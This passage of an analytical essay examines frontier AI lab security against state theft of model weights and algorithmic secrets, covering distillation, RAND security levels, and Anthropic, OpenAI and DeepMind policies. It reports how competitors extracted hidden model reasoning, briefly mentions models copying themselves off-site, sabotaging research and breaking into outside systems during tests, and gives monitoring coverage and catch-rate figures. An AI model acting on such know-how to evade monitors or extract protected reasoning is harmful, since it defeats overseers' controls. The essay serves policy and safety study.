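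These counts come from a competitor, and not every exchange became training material. Moonshot, for example, secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as those of its own model, Kimi. It saved at least some of these exchanges for training.

The companies particularly wanted Claude's reasoning, the working it produces before an answer. Anthropic withholds the full text and sends a coded reference to it instead. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full reasoning. Another company sent more than 12,000 requests, each trying a different technique to expose the reasoning. A few worked, and the company used them in a larger campaign.

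Distillation copies a model's capabilities but not its safeguards, and the gains can extend beyond the subjects of the questions put to the original model. Anthropic found in its own research that a distilled model can help with dangerous biology or hacking even when the harvested answers contain little about either.

But the answers do not contain the weights or the training recipe, with small exceptions. RAND notes, for example, that researchers have recovered one table of weights from OpenAI models through ordinary customer access. Michael Kratsios, the American president's science adviser, wrote in April 2026 that the copies also do not reproduce the full capabilities of the American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

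Distillation also requires access to the model. Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against its Mythos models, which it does not offer to the general public. A lab could therefore protect an automated AI researcher from distillation by keeping it in-house, but the lab's employees would still know how they had made it.

Competitors can also use the models that labs sell for their own AI research. Alibaba used Claude this way, including for work on new architectures. A company doing this may rediscover some of a lab's secrets with the help of the lab's own product.

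### The cryptographic findings

Some small, dangerous secrets are not about AI. By early December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had told the US government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages and payments. *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research. In the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), the companies announced no pause. They wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and that they had restricted access to the findings.

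The details are unpublished, but an attack on a cipher can often fit into a few pages of mathematics. The insider calculation therefore applies here too, and a thief might not need a data centre to profit. Stealing the weights could also expose the findings. The companies said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, but a thief with the weights could remove such safeguards and ask the model to find the weaknesses again.

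The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume its discoveries will stay in one country or a few labs. Users can replace a weak cipher, so the weakness only has to stay secret until they do. A lab has no comparable remedy when a competitor learns its training methods.

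### Whether secrets needed protecting first

Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* that algorithmic secrets needed AGI-level security years before weights did. In his view, it hardly mattered in 2024 if China stole the weights of GPT-4, because they were of little use without the recipe behind them. But the labs were already working out the methods that would lead to AGI, and a leak could not be undone. He expected these methods to be worth a 10- to 100-fold increase in computing power, whereas he estimated that American export controls on chips raised Chinese labs' computing costs perhaps threefold. He predicted that without better security, key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months.

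He also thought the secrets could be defended, since probably only dozens of people at a lab need the details of any one breakthrough. Trading firms still make money from strategies that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. However, trading firms mostly have to worry about competitors, while a lab may face a state's intelligence service. If 30 people know a secret and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of being compromised, the chance of at least one spy is about 14 per cent.

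The usual reply is that followers rediscover most secrets anyway. RAND notes that a secret's "shelf life", the time it remains an advantage, may be only weeks for some secrets and years for others. On the eight-month doubling trend, a tenfold advantage requires a lead of about 27 months, and a hundredfold one about 53. Dean assumed that China was only about six months behind, a lead worth a factor of about 1.7.

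But leaks may be why the lead is so short. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI previewed its own. DeepSeek appeared to have rediscovered the method quickly, but David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that it had distilled OpenAI's models, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal. A short lead therefore doesn't show that secrecy would have been worthless. Aschenbrenner's prediction, whose deadline passed in mid-2026, is also hard to score because outsiders often can't tell a stolen idea from a rediscovered one.

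The reply is strongest for ideas that are visible in the product, such as reasoning at length. It is weaker for secrets that users can't see, such as a trick that stabilizes training or a record of failed experiments. A lab could focus on protecting the newest of these secrets for some months, which is easier than keeping everything secret for years.

Automated AI research would make those months more valuable. If AI systems tripled the pace of algorithmic progress at the leading lab, six months of its work would produce an almost 5-fold gain instead of a 1.7-fold one, and a follower without such systems would need longer to rediscover the same advances.

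## Which level short timelines require, and when

The critics' second premise is that a lab's weights and secrets must be safe from the most capable states by the time AGI arrives. Because "AGI" is too vague to set a deadline, most plans for short timelines tie the deadline to how much an AI system contributes to building its successor. The plans differ on how large that contribution must be and on whether SL4 is enough.

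### What the plans demand

In *What's the short timeline plan?*, Hobbhahn wanted SL4 or higher by the time an AI can replace a top researcher at a leading lab with no loss of ability. His median date for that was 2027, and he expected AI companies to have between 10,000 and a million automated researchers a year later. The plan's only other minimum requirement is that the first AI to greatly speed up safety research is not secretly scheming against its developers.

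Security is a minimum requirement because the lab's other safeguards don't apply to a copy of the model on someone else's machines, whether a thief stole it or the model copied itself there. Hobbhahn also wanted labs to prevent intruders and their own staff from running large, unmonitored fine-tuning jobs, which could change a model's behaviour even if it never left the lab.

Hobbhahn imagined one or a few projects, almost certainly American and under government protection, that would keep their best model from the public and use it for safety work. The model might do 100 years' worth of human safety research in less than a year, and the lab would use the results to make the next model safe. He doubted that a lab could carry out all of RAND's SL5 recommendations in two to three years, so he told labs to pick the most important ones. "SL4 or higher" may therefore partly reflect what he thought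 a lab could manage.

In the other post from that month, his colleague at Apollo Research wanted SL5 and treated it as the obvious level for a technology that could cause a catastrophe. The colleague expected labs to build models that warrant SL5 before they can secure them at that level.

The choice between the two levels depends on how badly a state wants the model. SL4 should stop a state's standard operations, but not the few it gives top priority. SL4 is therefore enough if no state makes the lab a top-priority target. That is hard to believe if the lab has a model that can replace the best AI researchers, because few things would be worth more to a foreign intelligence agency. Considering only the threat, the colleague has the better case.

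A third researcher, who thought such a plan paid too little attention to security, wanted SL5 for the weights once AI speeds up AI research tenfold. Soon afterwards, the lab would need the same protection for its algorithmic secrets and against unauthorised use of the model on its own computers. A foreign agency might, for example, run its weapons research on the lab's chips without stealing the weights. The researcher expected labs to need even stronger security shortly after that, because a state might then make an unprecedented effort.

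This researcher also put a number on "state-proof". Even if stealing the weights were among China's three highest-priority cyberattacks of the year, it should have an 80 to 90 per cent chance of failing for two years. Dean's WSL5 comes close to this. At 95 per cent for each attempt, the chance of defeating four independent attempts is

0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81

which is just inside the range, and a fifth attempt lowers it to 0.77. Top-priority operations are rare and slow, so four against one lab in two years would already be a lot.

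But the criterion covers one lab, and a thief can choose among several. If three labs hold similar models, each meets the criterion, and the risks are independent, the chance that none of them has its weights stolen within two years is only 51 per cent (0.8³) to 73 per cent (0.9³).

"Tenfold" can also mean either that AI software progress runs ten times as fast or that AI supplies ten times as much research labour. Ten times the labour may speed up progress by much less than tenfold, because experiments also need chips and time. In that case, the researcher thought SL5 was less clearly the top priority, but still wanted it.

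*Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, also from January 2025, sets the earliest deadline. It says an imaginary lab called Magma should prepare "extreme security" before AI makes the lab's software research three times as fast as it was with 2024's systems. The paper describes this threshold as fairly arbitrary and estimates that a threefold gain in software research would speed up overall AI progress by perhaps 1.5 times. Until then, Magma builds better models about as fast as it can, on the reasoning that models below the threshold are probably too weak to cause an extreme catastrophe. It must still start early on some defences, such as new security features in chips, because they take so long to develop.

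The Magma plan puts protecting weights ahead of protecting algorithmic secrets, the reverse of Aschenbrenner's order. Once a model can do research, its weights let a thief generate new algorithmic secrets on demand. A thief who takes only the secrets gets what the lab has already discovered, and the lab can still decide whether to discover more. The two orders are compatible because Aschenbrenner was writing about GPT-4, which could not do research, so the knowledge in people's heads was worth more than the model.

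### What AI 2027 forecasts

AI 2027 is a forecast, so its dates are when Dean expected labs to reach each level, not when they should. In his account, American labs had little reason to tighten security in 2025, because open Chinese models were close behind and researchers worked faster with easy access to the weights. In 2026, models begin to speed up AI research. A lead of about six months over China can then compound, which makes it worth defending, and the leading lab reaches WSL3.

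China steals the lab's best model anyway in early 2027. The US government finds out within a month, the lab moves to WSL4, and a top-priority government effort gets it to WSL5 by late 2027, about a year after it reached WSL3. The lab doesn't reach SSL5 until 2028. By then it has relocated its remaining researchers and cut its networks off from the outside, and superhuman AI systems do much of the surveillance.

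Dean based several of his estimates partly on anonymous polls at AI security workshops. Those polled largely agreed that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030.

| Source | Kind | Level | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbhahn | Recommendation | SL4 or higher, with secrets protected too | When an AI can replace a top researcher |
| Hobbhahn's Apollo colleague | Recommendation | SL5 | When AI could cause a catastrophe |
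| The tenfold criterion | Recommendation | SL5 for weights, then for secrets and internal use | When AI speeds up AI research tenfold |
| *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* | Recommendation | "Extreme security" in preparation | Before AI speeds up software research threefold |
| Dean, for AI 2027 | Forecast | WSL3 | 2026 |
| | Forecast | WSL4, after a theft | Early 2027 |
| | Forecast | WSL5 | Late 2027 |
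| | Forecast | SSL5 | 2028 |

If the forecast came true, the leading lab would meet none of the recommendations. By December 2027, the scenario's best model can speed up AI research a thousandfold, so the lab reaches WSL5 long after the tenfold criterion would have required it. The forecast has held up fairly well so far. The security reviews that the *Financial Times* cited put OpenAI and Anthropic roughly where Dean expected the leading lab to be by the end of 2026.

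### How near the triggers are

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) gives the most detailed public figures. It estimates that Claude led about 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude "leads" a task when it can do most of the work from a general instruction while a person only supervises. This is one step below full autonomy, which Claude had not reached on any of the work measured.

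IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the method. Anthropic took about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents and grouped them into 542 categories, some nested inside others. Claude investigated how people did the tasks and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model then gave each a level from 0 (no AI) to 5 (full autonomy), so Claude was both the subject of the study and the judge.

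A share of the work is not a speed. Suppose AI did a fraction *f* of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before. Research would then speed up by a factor of

*s* = 1 / (1 − *f*)

With *f* at 26 per cent, the factor is 1.35. A threefold gain would need 67 per cent and a tenfold gain 90 per cent. The formula doesn't count Claude's help with most of the work it doesn't lead, which would raise the factor. Anthropic put more than 90 per cent of all the work at the level of collaboration or above. The formula also leaves out the time taken by tasks that Claude leads and the time experiments spend waiting for chips, both of which would lower the factor.

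Anthropic's own judgement of its speed fits this rough range. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. That speedup is below even the Magma plan's threefold threshold.

The share may not stay there for long. A straight line through the February and August figures reaches 67 per cent in about June 2027 and 90 per cent near the end of that year. An S-shaped curve, the usual pattern when a new technology replaces an old one, would have reached 67 per cent in November 2026 and would reach 90 per cent in February 2027. Two points are too few to tell which curve is right, and the share may stall if the easiest work went first.

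OpenAI's figure of 3.1 days of agent work for every human day looks more advanced. If an agent's day were worth as much as a researcher's, OpenAI would have about four times the labour its staff supply alone. That is still well short of tenfold, and the figure measures research labour, which may grow much faster than research results.

Hobbhahn's trigger is harder to measure, because a top researcher's value lies partly in choosing what to try next. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude scored 51 per cent in November 2025 and 64 per cent the following April, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. That is quick progress on a skill many people expected to stay human for longer, though choosing a good next step falls far short of producing a good research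 programme.

Google DeepMind reported less change. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's October safety report on the model of that name, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI was automating some parts of the work, but people were still involved.

A month later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which can happen without making the whole process much faster. Even so, it is odd for a major factor in progress not to speed it up significantly. An interview about faster launches is also weaker evidence than a safety report.

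In a September essay summarized in cnBeta's *Google被传接近实现“递归自我改进”突破 AI行业减速呼声引发新争议* (2026), Dario Amodei wrote that AI progress had clearly sped up since the summer, partly because AI was doing more of the work of building AI. He was arguing for a slowdown at the time, and some critics suspected that large labs wanted one to hold back smaller competitors.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had privileged access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain about it.

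On this evidence, no lab had publicly reached the threefold or tenfold trigger by autumn 2026, but Anthropic could reach either in 2027. The trigger of Hobbhahn's colleague, a technology that could cause a catastrophe, may already have been reached. The hacking abilities behind Astra's "critical" rating would be dangerous if Astra were stolen, whether or not it can do AI research.

### If rivals are only months behind

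Expensive security seems pointless if a rival will soon have an equally good model of its own, or if anyone will be able to download one. But even the six-month lead that Dean assumed may matter much more once AI does the research. At ten times the normal pace, a lab makes 60 months of ordinary progress in that time. On the eight-month doubling trend, this would be worth a factor of

2^(60/8) ≈ 180

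compared with 1.7 at the normal pace. The true figure would probably be lower, because a shortage of chips would hold the research back, and the rival's own AI would start to accelerate six months later. But stealing the weights would close the gap at once.

Hobbhahn's colleague asked a harder question. Suppose that one lab is completely secure, and that other Western groups, and perhaps Chinese ones, build AGI within a year anyway. What has the security achieved? The colleague thought it could end well only if

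- it is safe for many groups to have AGI, or
- something stops the others within that year, such as a government that shuts them down or a leading lab that buys them out, or
- the few groups that get there are all secure, and something later keeps AGI from everyone else, including terrorists.

The colleague thought that only strong intervention by the US government, or a crippling world war, would prevent several groups from getting AGI. If it intervened, the government would most likely start its own project or join with one company, and stop everyone else under its control from advancing. A company that already had tight security would be a natural partner. If the government did nothing, the colleague expected several poorly protected companies to build AGI, which would then spread, probably with catastrophic results. The colleague saw a more than 20 per cent chance that timelines are short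 and no company holds a crucial secret.

So security at one lab mainly buys time, and its value depends on how the lab uses that time. Hobbhahn would use it for safety research, and *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* shows why a few months might matter, since eight months of research at ten times the normal pace would produce more than six years of ordinary progress. A secure lead also lets a lab slow down, for example to investigate a worrying test result, without being overtaken at once. After a theft, the thief can carry on while the lab investigates. A lab that never intends to slow down gets much less safety from the same security.

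Other labs also need to be secure, because a state that fails to breach the leading lab can try the runner-up. *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* therefore favours defences that other labs can easily copy, such as security features built into widely used chips.

### A thief with too few chips

A shortage of chips would hold a thief back most if AI did all the research. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic has described a scenario of full recursive self-improvement in which only computing power limits progress. If progress were proportional to computing power, a thief with a tenth of the lab's chips would match the lab on the day of the theft, then advance a tenth as fast and fall behind again. Today, clever researchers can partly make up for a shortage of chips, but in that scenario the lab's AI would be as clever as the thief's, and the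 lab could run more copies of it.

This weakens the case for SL5 if the fear is that a rival will win a long race. It weakens the case less if a thief can come back for the next model. A state can also concentrate the chips it has. In the AI 2027 scenario, China starts to merge its AI companies into one national effort in mid-2026.

A shortage of computing power would also do little to prevent many kinds of misuse. An agency that wants to break into a power company or design a weapon may need only a few copies of the model. An intruder who gains control of the lab's machines can use the lab's chips, which is why the tenfold criterion covers unauthorised internal use as well as theft.

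### Whether any level stops a state

A veteran of formal security work rejected the tenfold criterion as unrealistic, arguing that nobody can reasonably expect to protect a file in use for two years against a state's top-priority operation. The veteran thought the only reliable protection would be never to create the file. RAND's measures would not be enough, in this view, partly because the 2024 list left out a whole set of standard spying techniques. RAND's 2026 report on secrets has since added several of these, such as hidden recording devices.

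The veteran also doubted that any company would accept SL5's isolation and its limits on suppliers. In the veteran's past jobs, organisations had asked for high assurance, heard what it would take, and refused. They then usually built something much weaker and called it equivalent.

The experts RAND consulted disagreed about whether a lab can keep out the strongest states, and public evidence cannot settle the question. The veteran's prediction about companies is easier to test, because isolation is hard to fake in front of competent inspectors. If the veteran is right about either states or companies, a lab should prepare for the aftermath of a theft. Preparing would mean admitting that its defences will probably fail, which the veteran expected companies to avoid.

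A lab still benefits from imperfect security, because each level it reaches reduces the number of groups that could steal its model. At SL4, only a few countries could still succeed, and each would have to use one of its handful of top-priority operations to do so.

Hobbhahn's colleague argued that it matters who those last few are, because the states with the best hackers don't want terrorists to have AGI either. A state that stole a model would probably guard it and share it with allies at most. *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* adds that slowing a state down is useful in itself, because if a theft takes a year instead of a month, the thief ends up with an old model.

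The weakness of partial security is that a stolen model can be stolen again. A state that can break into an SL4 lab does not necessarily have SL4 defences of its own, since attack and defence are different skills, and other thieves can take the model from whoever guards it worst. Fewer thieves still means fewer copies, so SL4 is worth building even if SL5 is out of reach, but it does not answer the critics' premise, which concerns the most capable states.

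### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Security that keeps spies out can also block legitimate outside scrutiny. In METR's assessment of Anthropic, for example, METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions. The company said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose the removals and describe in general terms what was missing.

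That assessment covered how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, which is also what the threefold and tenfold triggers measure. The public therefore has to take METR's and Anthropic's word on whether the lab has reached the point where it needs stronger security.

Secrecy also concentrates power. *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* counts among its extreme risks both a takeover by AI and a takeover by people who use AI to disempower democratic governments. If a lab kept its best model from the public, secured it against state attackers, and limited access to perhaps 100 people, those people would be well placed to attempt the second kind of takeover. Theft would be a poor remedy, because it would give the model to a foreign intelligence service without giving the public any more say.

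Inspectors inside the lab would be better. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to its own risk staff's, so they can verify its safety practices and report incidents. This weakens security, because every inspector who learns the secrets is another person a state can recruit. If 0.5 per cent of people with access are compromised, adding 20 inspectors to 100 staff raises the chance of at least one spy from 39 to 45 per cent.

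The conflict is sharper for secrets than for weights. A lab can secure a weights file of several terabytes and still publish its safety tests, its incidents and the share of its research that AI leads, since none of this helps a thief copy the file. But explaining why research has sped up may reveal the methods that competitors want. Hobbhahn asked companies to publish their detailed safety plans with only the secret information removed, but as those secrets come to include how AI does the research, companies will have to remove more of each plan.

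## What the labs promise and say they have built

The critics' third premise is that the labs fall well short of security that could withstand a state. Anthropic largely concedes this in its documents. It designed its current defences against criminals, corporate spies and employees who have no access to the weights, and it excludes targeted attacks by states. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published less about which attackers they expect to stop.

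### The ASL-3 Security Standard

Anthropic manages catastrophic risks under a voluntary policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Until February 2026, the RSP set danger thresholds and required stronger protection for any model that crossed one. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) was the strongest protection Anthropic had used. It was required mainly for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed that threshold.

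Part of ASL-3 deals with misuse by customers, and the rest, the ASL-3 Security Standard, deals with theft of model weights. Anthropic wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that the standard required it to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The standard covered hacktivists, criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. Anthropic excluded state programmes that target it specifically, whether through novel attacks or by compromising an employee. It also excluded about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that could build new attacks from zero-days.

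The standard does not cite a RAND level, but in RAND's terms it covers most of OC3 and excludes the targeted state operations of OC4 and OC5.

Anthropic excluded the strongest attackers because it expected testing to confirm that the model would not make them much more dangerous. That makes sense for the weapons threshold, because a state that can mount a targeted attack on an AI company probably already employs trained biologists and would gain little from a model that helps beginners. The reasoning fails for a model that can do AI research, because a state would want such a model for itself.

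### The insider amendment

On 14 May 2025, eight days before activating ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the standard. It had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from its scope, but the revision excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic (2026) described this in its log of policy changes as a minor revision to a footnote.

A sophisticated insider is anyone, regardless of skill, who has standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Any other insider is basic. A researcher who works with the weights every day counts as sophisticated even if they know little about hacking, and a skilled hacker in the sales department may count as basic. After the amendment, the standard no longer required protection against the employees best placed to steal the weights.

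Anthropic gave its reasons in a changelog that is now part of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The weapons threat it was considering depended on many people having an unguarded model, and it thought they were more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than through theft. The few employees who could steal the model added little to that risk. The other relevant threat was an AI system sabotaging the company's research from the inside, which does not require stolen weights.

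The first reason is sound if the thief keeps the weights private. But an employee could publish them, and then everyone would have a model without safeguards. RAND's scores for planted job candidates suggest that an employee is also one of a state's most promising routes to the weights. Critics have disputed whether Anthropic met even the amended standard.

### What Anthropic built for ASL-3

Anthropic announced more than 100 new security controls when it activated ASL-3. An employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. This access expires automatically. Company laptops run only approved software. Changes to sensitive code need extra reviews and a cryptographic signature, and Claude helps review the routine ones. Anthropic also plants decoys to expose intruders, and its October 2024 plans included fake model weights.

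The least conventional control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Anthropic called its first version preliminary and hoped eventually to lower the limits until a thief could hardly copy the weights before someone noticed. It said it might one day have to move the weights to networks with no outside connection, as RAND recommends at SL5.

The company did not publish the limit. A loose limit might delay a theft by days and a tight one by years, so outsiders can't tell whether the control comes close to RAND's ceiling for SL4.

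At the time, 5.2 per cent of Anthropic's employees worked in security or closely related roles, just above the bottom of the 5 to 10 per cent range expected under the standard. The company also listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its controls as remaining work.

### From requirements to goals

Anthropic's earlier Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company not to train or deploy a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. That was close to the kind of binding commitment that could answer the critics. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped this commitment. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe.

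The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It names a RAND level only in the recommendations, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic kept this division in version 3.4, effective 8 July.

| When AI can... | Anthropic's own security plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
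| Help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | Roughly SL4, depending on the strongest plausible attackers |
| Fully automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Complete ambitious "moonshot" security projects; log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats | Roughly SL4, plus controls that would stop even a malicious chief executive |

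The last row matters most for short timelines. Anthropic thinks that once AI can do the company's research, no user or team, even one backed by a top-tier state, should become significantly more able to cause a catastrophe by stealing weights. Anthropic itself plans to have completed research into stopping such attackers by then, but that research could show that a defence does not work or will take years to build. By April 2026, Anthropic had launched the moonshot projects and replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals.

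The recommendation for the industry also has a gap. Anthropic wants defences matched to the strongest plausible attackers, except those bound by a credible international safety regime. Without such a regime, the defences would have to stop states running top-priority operations, which SL4 is not meant to do.

Anthropic still makes some firm promises, but they depend on its competitors. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it says it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it says it will delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies when several labs are close in capability and at least one is careless, which is the case critics worry about most. Anthropic says only that it may pause in that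 case.

### When the stronger measures are due

Anthropic's plans for automated research take effect at a threshold that it has rewritten twice since February. Under version 3.4, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if AI progress runs at double its earlier pace, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

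Anthropic explains "double" with an example. Suppose that a normal year brings three times as much computing power and makes algorithms three times as efficient, a ninefold gain altogether. At double the pace, a year brings two years' worth of gains:

9² = 81

This threshold comes later than the one in *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, which calls for extreme security to be ready before AI speeds up overall progress by about 1.5 times.

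The July revision may delay it further. Anthropic decided that the second test would not be met if AI made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but the overall pace stayed the same or slowed, because it wants the test to detect runaway acceleration. If AI tripled the speed of research while the problems became three times harder, the observed pace would not change and the lab would not meet the test, even though a thief would get a model that triples research speed. What a model can do for a thief is a better measure for deciding how well to guard it, and the replacement test comes closer to measuring that.

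Anthropic's August risk report included a test of how close its models were to replacing its research staff. The blogger thezvi relays the results in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Models tried to find the root causes of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved, excluding those its Mythos Preview model handled reliably. An unreleased model known as Model 2 solved 62.8 per cent. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85 per cent would indicate a model that could fully replace its research staff.

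### The 2026 risk reports

Version 3.0 also introduced risk reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. In the security appendices of its February *Risk Report* (2026), it again excluded targeted state attacks, the ten or so elite non-state groups and sophisticated insiders. In 2025, the company had argued that it did not need to stop these attackers. In the 2026 report, it also said that it was not yet able to, because stopping sophisticated insiders, or states with novel zero-day attacks, would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

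The appendix lists ten notable controls, several of them familiar from 2025:

- limits on how fast data can leave
- a second person's approval for access to the weights
- a list of approved software for employees' devices
- physical security keys
- access only from approved devices
- a ban on storing weights outside a defined perimeter
- hourly logins for the most privileged accounts
- separation between networks
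- central monitoring
- rejection of sensitive operations that come from unapproved locations, even with a valid password.

Many of these measures match RAND's for SL2 and SL3. They also make attacks harder for outsiders but barely hinder insiders. Someone with an approved laptop, a genuine key and a legitimate reason to use the weights passes most of the checks. The remaining safeguards against that person are the second approver, the limits on outgoing data and the monitoring.

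According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, Anthropic again put sophisticated insiders and states with novel zero-day chains out of scope. It also said that no frontier developer, itself included, currently met the bar for stopping them. The admission about itself is stronger evidence than the claim about competitors, because Anthropic knows its own defences far better. The claim about competitors also suits Anthropic, since a shared failing looks less like negligence, but it is consistent with the security reviews that the *Financial Times* cited in December.

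Anthropic expected the problem to get harder for three reasons, according to a summary on ai.rud.is. The company keeps adding computing power from suppliers whose security varies. Models improve faster than defences, which helps attackers. As labs close the easier routes to a model's abilities by checking customers' identities and blocking distillation, stealing the weights becomes more attractive.

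The defences against distillation are incomplete. Customers see only a summary of Claude's long reasoning. On Claude Fable 5, a smaller model also shortens and paraphrases comments of 50 to 500 tokens that Claude makes between steps of a task. When Anthropic trained other models on the altered transcripts, the gains from copying fell clearly for coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. The company described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them.

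Anthropic has also expanded its monitoring of its own models. In February, an AI supervisor covered more than 90 per cent of employees, checking at least a tenth of the code edits and commands that Claude made for them. It raised about 10,000 flags a week. Other models filtered and summarised these, and a researcher read about 20 full transcripts. The supervisor caught 91 per cent of 187 simulated attacks in a test that did not include the filter. By August, according to ai.rud.is, one monitor covered all the reasoning from the most common agent software, and researchers reviewed about 50 cases a week. A second monitor sampled only 0.2 per cent of some other internal traffic. The August report also disclosed some unauthorised use of Mythos Preview by contractors, who did not gain access to the weights.

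The main worry is that these defences now protect Model 2, which Anthropic keeps for internal use and considers somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5, its most capable model outside the company. thezvi, who otherwise praised the report's candour, thought it would be extremely bad if someone stole Model 2 and objected that Anthropic was still guarding its weights only to ASL-3. States cannot distil a model that is kept in-house, which gives them more reason to try to steal its weights.

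### The spring 2026 security drive

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes Anthropic's largest reported security effort. Anthropic published it on 31 August, after its models had broken into outside systems during tests, but most of the security work predated those incidents. In early April, the security team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers.

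The team then directed a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved temporarily to security, reliability and privacy, some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

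By then, fewer people and automated programs had standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. The computing clusters blocked all outgoing traffic by default, and internal services had to authenticate to one another. The company had also retired old infrastructure and tightened the isolated environments where its workloads run.

This is better evidence of intent than a policy document, because pausing new features costs a company money. It also suggests that a lab can make substantial changes in months, which slightly weakens the critics' claim that the work takes years. But Anthropic gave no before-and-after figures, such as how many accounts had lost access, and did not claim to have reached a higher level. The August risk report, which covered the company up to mid-July, still put targeted state attacks out of scope.

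### OpenAI

OpenAI's counterpart to the RSP is its Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version defines two danger levels, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, for cybersecurity, and for AI that improves itself. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing a High model, and during development of a Critical one. The framework's security controls include layered defences, restricted access, secure software development, monitoring and independent audits. OpenAI did not tie them to a RAND level or say which classes of attacker they should stop.

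OpenAI counts a model as Critical for self-improvement if it amounts to a superhuman AI researcher, or if, for several months, it produces generational improvements in a fifth of the time they took in 2024. OpenAI promised to halt development at Critical until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. As written, this promise is stronger than Anthropic's current policy because it includes a halt. But OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

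GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating for cybersecurity made that rule matter in practice. The 2025 version would have required OpenAI to define Critical security before developing such a model further. How much that protects Astra depends on which attackers the standard covers.

In 2024, OpenAI said that access to the storage holding its research models' weights needed approval from more than one person, and that its research systems could send data only to approved destinations. Restricting destinations is useful, but a thief who controls an approved one can still remove a large file quickly unless the lab also limits the volume of outgoing data. In 2025, OpenAI raised its maximum reward for reporting security flaws from $20,000 to $100,000. That July, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had also introduced fingerprint checks, kept some technology on offline computers and restricted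 which employees could discuss sensitive projects.

The company has also recruited people who know how states attack. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, joined its board in June 2024, and press reports in November 2026 described hiring from US intelligence agencies. Such people can bring knowledge of attacks missing from RAND's published list, but not their former agencies' infrastructure or legal powers.

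### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale to set its security targets. Its Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, recommends security roughly in line with SL2 for models that could give significant help with mass-casualty weapons or serious cyberattacks. The recommendation rises to SL3 once AI substantially accelerates AI progress, and to SL4 once it can fully automate AI research at competitive cost.

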